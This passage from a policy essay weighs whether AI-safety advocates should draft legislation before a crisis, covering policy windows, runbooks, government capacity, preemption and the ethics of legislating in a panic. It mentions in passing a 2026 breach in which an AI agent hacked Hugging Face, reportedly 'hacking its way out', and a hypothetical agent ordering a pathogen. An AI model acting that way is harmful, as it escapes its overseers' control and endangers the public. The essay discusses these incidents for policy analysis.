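None of these proposals rates good on all five questions in any of the three crises. The AI Kill Switch Act comes close for escaped agents, where only its record and capacity fall short of good. Of the proposals that fit all three crises, the November revision of the FRONTIER Act has the fewest poor ratings. Its only poor rating is for capacity, and its rating for text will improve when Trahan publishes the full bill. Chip controls are the closest to enactment but fit none of the crises, though the Nvidia scandal suggests a determined sponsor can succeed despite a loose fit. Whistleblower protection is the only proposal without a poor rating in any column, but it would do the least to stop a dangerous model because it only works if an employee notices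 the danger and reports it.

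## Should advocates prepare for a crisis, and how?

No AI proposal on the table in December 2026 is ready on every count, so supporters could spend the time before the next serious incident on drafting, hearings and sponsors. That takes staff and money they could otherwise use to press for whatever Congress might pass now. The case for preparing has four premises:

1. Crises open short windows in which Congress passes laws it would otherwise refuse.
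2. What Congress passes then comes largely from proposals that already exist.
3. Text from people outside government can be among those proposals.
4. A law built on prepared text is better than what would happen without it.

gabsherm calls the conclusion a hypothesis and expects later interviews to change parts of it. That caution is sensible, because the argument needs all four premises at once. Take some invented numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a crisis opens a window in the next three years, a 60% chance that Congress then borrows existing text, and a 10% chance that the text is a particular group's. The group's draft has a 3% chance of becoming law this way (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1).

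A 3% chance could be worth several salaries if the law might prevent a catastrophe. But its value also depends on how much better the law is than what would have happened otherwise. If the law is worse, preparing it well makes harm more likely.

### Shocks that nobody connects with AI

People in AI policy often defend unpopular proposals by predicting a wake-up call, an event alarming enough to change the politics. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, says he thinks they rely on this too much. He accepts that AI could do serious harm but doubts that the harm will arrive in a form that helps anyone pass a good law.

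A moderate disaster may never happen. If safeguards stop casual misuse, the first people to get past them may be determined and well funded, and the first harm the public sees may be enormous. Near misses, such as a supplier becoming suspicious of an AI agent's order for a pathogen, rarely make national news. Job losses may be too gradual to make headlines in any one month.

People may also see the harm but miss AI's part in it. A cyberattack that relied on an AI model could look like the work of an unusually skilled gang, and Congress would respond with rules on firewalls. After an engineered pandemic, investigators might take years to trace the source, and by then most people would have lost interest.

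The Hugging Face breach partly supports Leicht's argument about near misses, since no safety law followed. But it got far more attention than his argument would suggest, and the public heard from the start that an AI agent was responsible. They learned this because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose what they knew, which a criminal gang would not do.

Leicht proposes getting better at identifying AI's role in a harm while the public still cares. A law on incident reporting would help with this, which is a good reason to pursue one before more ambitious measures, since an incident that nobody reports cannot open a policy window.

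Elections are worth preparing for as well as disasters. In January, Leicht (2026) predicted in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that a policy window might open after the November elections, because few members of the new Congress would be content to have done nothing about AI. He expected it to close around late 2027, when presidential candidates would rather campaign on the issue than settle it. In an August interview, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he added that politicians did not yet know what to ask for. By December they had several bills to choose from but little agreement.

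A crisis may also open a window too small for an ambitious proposal. Leicht (2024) writes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that policy groups worked hard to use the attention that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but that the window was too small for their ambitions. A group could allow for this by drafting both a reporting duty that might pass after a modest scandal and a licensing system for a much worse crisis.

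### How an outsider's draft gets in

The second premise holds best for complicated rules such as audits and licensing, which officials cannot draft in a few days. The third premise is weaker. The bank rescue, the cyber incident law and the PATRIOT Act all came from relationships inside government, as gabsherm concedes, so none of them shows an advocacy group's draft becoming law.

gabsherm's reply is that outsiders can build such relationships beforehand. Members of Congress take cues from people they already trust, often their own staff, and groups that have known the staff for years get a hearing first. A former White House official gave Statecraft, an interview newsletter, a similar account of the executive branch, where policy depends heavily on who is in the room and who has heard about it. This also fits the finding that policymakers after 11 September turned to established groups rather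 than newcomers.

The ACLU's work in 2001 is fairly close to a counterexample. The ACLU drafted Bob Barr's letter of objections to the administration's bill, and negotiators later softened at least one of the provisions listed in the letter. But it had spent decades making itself known in Congress, and it was asking for changes to someone else's bill.

Outsiders also moved quickly in July 2026. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) used that month's breach of Hugging Face to argue for better rules on sharing information. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reports that California's legislature was advancing SB 813, the 2025 bill on outside verification of AI developers, around the time METR published its investigation. State legislatures may be the easier place for an outsider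 to start.

So a weaker version of the third premise is defensible. An outside group can supply text if someone inside government adopts it, but the group has to accept that this person may change the text, trade half of it away or take the credit.

### The Maginot Line

Even if the first three premises hold, a prepared law might be a bad one. Leicht's example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications on France's border with Germany. In his account, German threats in the 1930s alarmed the French, who hurried to finish a line designed for an infantry attack like those of the First World War. In 1940 German motorised forces went round it through the Ardennes.

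The actual chronology of the Maginot Line makes it a more awkward example for advocates of preparation. The French parliament had approved the line by January 1930, three years before Hitler took power. France already had a plan when the alarm came, and the money and attention went to that plan. Aviation security went wrong in a similar way, because experts had spent the 1990s preparing for bombs in luggage rather than for hijackers.

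Leicht expects the first big AI shock to involve a fairly marginal harm, partly because companies work hardest to prevent the worst ones. For instance, a faked video of a senior official might cause a stock-market panic. Congress would then pass a law on deepfakes, new people would dominate the debate, and most politicians would have settled their views on AI before a more dangerous event occurred. He thinks there may be only one such chance to legislate.

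That last claim is probably too strong. Congress passed major aviation security laws after 1988, 1996 and 2001, and each drew on the previous debates. O'Donovan's research also suggests that policy windows tend to open after several events. But aviation is an unusually easy case, because airports changed slowly between disasters. AI models may change so much between the first and second shocks that the first law covers few of them.

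In a later essay, *Seductive Salience*, Leicht (2026) adds that public attention makes AI policy volatile. He argues that once people worry about AI and jobs, they will blame AI for unemployment whatever its cause, and a bill's fate will depend more on the economy than on its contents. He therefore wants to keep subjects that need precision, such as frontier safety rules, away from public attention for as long as possible.

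The breach produced an argument of this kind within days. On 28 July Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, presented the breach as exposing a large blind spot in AI policy in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026). The next day *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argued that the lesson was that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI had gone rogue. A legislator who read both would not have known which kind of bill to support.

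Some measures that sound safe could also make things worse. Suppose Congress reacts to a disaster by limiting the release of advanced models but lets companies keep training them. The public would be safer from existing products, but outside researchers could not study the new models in use, and the most capable systems would operate where few people can see them. Some safety advocates think such a rule would help, because a company that cannot sell its models attracts less investment and develops them more slowly. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has good evidence on which is larger.

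One answer to the worry about preparing for the wrong event is to choose measures that do well in many possible futures. *AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, offers European governments twenty policy options meant to work in five scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to systems that automate their own improvement. However, a measure suited to every scenario may be too modest for the worst one.

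The other is Leicht's own advice to look for the best versions of bad ideas. Politicians will push the causes they already have, so an advocate should work out what a good law on each cause would contain. If members of Congress want a child-safety law, for example, he would steer them away from age checks and towards tests for models that flatter or deceive their users. Those tests would also help with the dangers that worry safety researchers. This makes the fourth premise a comparison between the draft and what would happen without it. If Congress is going to pass something anyway, the draft only has to be better than the likely alternative. But if a law passes only because a draft was ready, that draft has to be better than no law, which is a harder standard.

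### Runbooks and rehearsals

Some practical advice on crisis planning comes from AI safety advocates. In early 2026, one advocate wrote a memo for an event, warning that AI policy could face a moment like February 2020, in the weeks before Covid-19 took over politics. The advocate had asked colleagues what they would do at such a moment, and they usually said they would fly to Washington and talk to everyone they knew.

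The memo recommends that every organisation working on AI keep a runbook, a list of specific tasks that staff can start as soon as a crisis hits. The runbook should cover the one to three crises the organisation thinks most likely, and staff should update it twice a year. They should also work backwards from the list to identify what they would wish they had done before the crisis. For example, if they plan to brief the staff of a particular committee, somebody has to meet those staff beforehand.

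After the July breach, the author heard from people who had found this kind of planning very helpful in their response. This is mildly encouraging at best, because these people already liked the idea, they were reporting how useful the planning felt, and nobody has compared them with organisations that had no plan. The author also admits to not having finished such a plan for their own job.

A related proposal assigns tasks for the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month after a crisis. One person drafts the public explanation and another briefs policymakers. The group agrees in advance which measure to request and which bad ideas to oppose. Supporters of the plan want to act quickly because they believe the dominant account of a crisis is settled within two or three days. They draw on research that distinguishes news stories about a single bad event from stories about a wider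 problem.

The July breach does not fit that timetable well. OpenAI took five days to announce that it was responsible, and the strangest details came out only in late August. An explanation settled in the first three days would have left out most of what mattered. A plan should probably allow for several rounds of news and for correcting the group's own early statements.

Advocates would also have to agree on what to ask for. The AI safety community disagrees over limits on release, so a plan that depends on all of it backing the same measures after a disaster looks optimistic. A smaller group could at least find out beforehand which measures its likely allies would oppose.

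An organisation that declares an emergency too early may also find that nobody listens the next time. In July, it was tempting to treat a serious incident as the decisive one. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post from that month, pointed instead to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, which it said had opened a brief window of attention while policymakers still worried about the wrong risks. Its author, who runs a think tank that briefs policymakers, asks readers to discount the claim for that reason. A written trigger for declaring an emergency, such as deaths that investigators tie to an AI system within days, would make such judgements easier to check.

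Governments need crisis plans more than advocates do, since officials will make the decisions. RAND runs exercises in which participants act as a committee of the National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI emergency. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* calls for American playbooks for AI incidents, and Chatham House wants governments to use existing technical networks.

One plan for such an emergency draws on the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy had thirteen days and about fifteen close advisers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, took three years to negotiate. If a president suddenly wants a deal with China to slow AI development, officials will have to verify it with satellites, spies and inspectors. An inspector could check by eye, for example, that a data centre lacks the fast cabling between server racks that large training runs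 need. The plan leaves elaborate cryptographic methods for later because it assumes that plenty of money and experts will become available once the crisis begins.

By the same reasoning, an advocacy group should give priority to work that will not attract funding in a crisis, or that takes too long to do during one.

### Building government capacity first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that the slow work of preparation is mainly inside government. They assume that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, that a technology with such military uses will need some government oversight, and that building the institutions will take years. They conclude that governments should hold back from strict rules for now but spend almost without limit on the capacity to write and enforce them.

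Their programme begins with disclosure by companies, which would publish safety plans and send more sensitive details to a federal office. Auditors would later check both. They say a Biden-era proposal for such reports would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers, secure ways to share findings with allies, better defences against the theft of models, and a permanent CAISI with more money. Britain gives its equivalent institute roughly ten times as much funding. The government could also keep a reserve corps of private-sector experts for emergencies.

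Good ready-made proposals would let agencies revise important definitions. California's SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of its passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The AI Kill Switch Act lets officials update its threshold to keep up with such changes.

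Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that a government with more regulatory power will misuse it. They cite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials abused emergency powers to punish the company for its position in contract negotiations. They therefore leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. They argue that testing models and hiring experts would help a government protect people without giving it much more ability to threaten them.

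This distinction is reasonable, but in the middle of a disaster, CAISI's experts might know exactly which model to stop and have no authority to stop it. Congress would then write that power in a hurry, when it is most likely to leave out safeguards. Someone who accepts the rest of the plan could still draft a narrow emergency power, with a judge's review and an expiry date, and hold the draft in reserve.

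The essay's argument also faces a political difficulty, because building capacity requires Congress to spend money before a crisis, and Congress has not even given CAISI a basis in law. But modest funding can pass in an annual spending or defence bill, while a licensing system probably cannot. The long delay in enforcing the REAL ID Act also suggests that building capacity should come first.

### Tasks before the next window

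The laws of 2001 to 2005 suggest fairly specific work for the sponsors of AI bills and the groups that support them.

Advocates should divide a bill on audits, incident reports and shutdown orders into sections that Congress can pass separately, as the sponsors of the AI OVERWATCH Act did when they moved its text between bills. gabsherm recommends proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation, but the Treasury's three-page request of 2008 suggests that a proposal can be too short. A one-page summary with the full text attached is safer.

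But when a proposal comes in separate pieces, Congress can adopt a power and leave out its safeguard, as it did in 2001 with the tracing of Internet traffic. Drafters cannot prevent this, but they can put the safeguard in the same section as the power, or even in the same sentence. Anyone who wants only the power then has to delete the safeguard openly.

Drafters should test their text against several imagined crises and at least one real one. Applying the Kill Switch Act to the July breach would have taken an afternoon and revealed the problem with its exemption for testing. Paying a hostile lawyer to look for such gaps would also help.

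Hearings are worth seeking even if the bill has no chance of passing that year, because they put objections on the record while there is still time to answer them. A vote without discussion is much less useful, as the Senate's 1999 clause on delayed-notice searches showed. Supporters should invite a critic to testify, since a record of only praise will persuade few people in a crisis.

Advocates need more than one sponsor, preferably in both parties. Nobody could have planned on the party switch that made Hollings and Sarbanes committee chairmen in 2001, and a group that had worked only with the previous chairmen would have had to start again. It therefore makes sense to know the senior members of both parties on each relevant committee, and their staff.

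The body that will carry out the law needs money and practice before it is given powers. For audits, CAISI could run a small programme in which two teams test the same model separately and compare results. Any disagreement would reveal a problem that would otherwise come up in court after the law passed. The programme would cost very little compared with a licensing system.

Finally, advocates should write the expiry date and the other limits themselves. The negotiators of the PATRIOT Act settled its sunset clause at the last minute and let one of the restraints, the right to sue over leaks, expire with the powers. A better draft would let an emergency power lapse after perhaps two years but keep in force the duties to record and report on its use. The drawback for supporters is that they would have to win the vote again after the fear had gone, perhaps against an industry that had grown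 much richer.

### Opponents with drafts of their own

Companies and their allies also prepare, usually with more money. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists, though many of them probably lobby on other subjects too. Anthropic has written a complete bill, and OpenAI published its list of requests two months after the breach. If a disaster happened tomorrow, a hurried congressional aide might well start from a company's text.

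Using company drafts would not necessarily be bad, since the companies understand the technology and have endorsed some real duties. But a company will tend to leave out rules that target its own weak points. Safety groups can prepare by comparing the company drafts with their own now, clause by clause, so that a legislative aide can see what the company drafts omit.

Supporters of preemption have been looking for a bill to attach it to. In January 2026, Leicht thought a child-safety bill was their most promising option because Democrats would find it hard to vote against one. The framework the White House released in March combined limits on state AI rules with federal protections for children, according to CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash*. After a crisis, supporters could present preemption as part of the response by arguing that fifty sets of state rules had failed and that only a national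 law would work, whether or not any state rule had contributed to the crisis.

Winter and Bullock suggest a counteroffer that advocates could draft in advance: a federal law that displaces state rules only on the subjects it covers. A federal duty to publish safety plans, for example, would replace state versions of that duty but leave other state rules in place. They think broad preemption would be especially dangerous if Congress enacted it before setting federal rules. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it might never pass a federal replacement or repeal the preemption.

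A small law can also relieve the pressure for a larger one. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that a chatbot bill would let politicians say they had acted on AI while measures on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons remained stalled. Advocates who support a modest law should therefore ask for a review date or a requirement to report to Congress, which would bring the subject up again.

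Leicht thinks both sides would do better to compromise before the public gets angry. He argues that companies that resist every rule give safety advocates a reason to stir up anger, and may then get much harsher rules. This advice depends on the companies believing that harsh rules are coming. The 2026 elections probably made that threat more credible, although most of the anger was about data centres.

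### Passing in fear what Congress refused in calm

Some people will object to this strategy. If Congress rejected a proposal in ordinary times, supporters who bring it back during a panic seem to be taking advantage of people who cannot think clearly. The supporters may even know that the public would reject it a year later. On this view, if a proposal can pass only in a crisis, that is evidence against it.

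The argument is good when legislators rejected the measure on its merits, but measures often fail for other reasons. House leaders never let members vote on Jim Leach's money-laundering bill, despite its nearly unanimous support in committee. A well-organised industry can block a popular measure for decades. In such cases the crisis does not overrule anyone's considered opinion, and may just get the measure a vote.

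A crisis can also give people new information. Someone who thought in August 2001 that weak cockpit doors were an acceptable risk had good reason to change their mind in September. The attacks gave no such reason to support secret searches of drug suspects' homes. So an advocate can ask whether the event would still persuade a fair-minded opponent once the fear had passed. If it wouldn't, the advocate is relying on fear to win support.

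People who defend crisis planning often argue that others will exploit the crisis if they don't. This is true, and it justifies opposing a bad bill and having a better alternative, but it does not justify passing one's own favourite measure regardless of what the event was about.

Leicht admits that his preference for quiet compromise has its own democratic problem, because it delays the public's say. He answers that elected representatives may reasonably try to find a solution first and let voters judge the record afterwards. But judging the record helps voters less if they can't easily undo the result, and a federal law is hard to reverse, as Winter and Bullock observe about preemption. People have less choice than they appear to have, whether legislators act before the public notices or while it is frightened.

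A group that has spent years preparing for a catastrophe has some reason to see one in every incident, and its donors may reward it for doing so. Even writers who urge advocates to prepare for warning shots insist that nobody should try to cause one, and that a good strategy must also work if none occurs.

Advocates can answer much of the ethical objection by publishing their text before a crisis, along with an honest account of who previously rejected it and why. Opponents then have time to respond, and members of Congress do not see a complicated bill for the first time on the night of the vote. Secrecy made sense for the Treasury's bank plan in 2008 because publishing it could have started a panic, but publishing a bill on audits or incident reporting is unlikely to.
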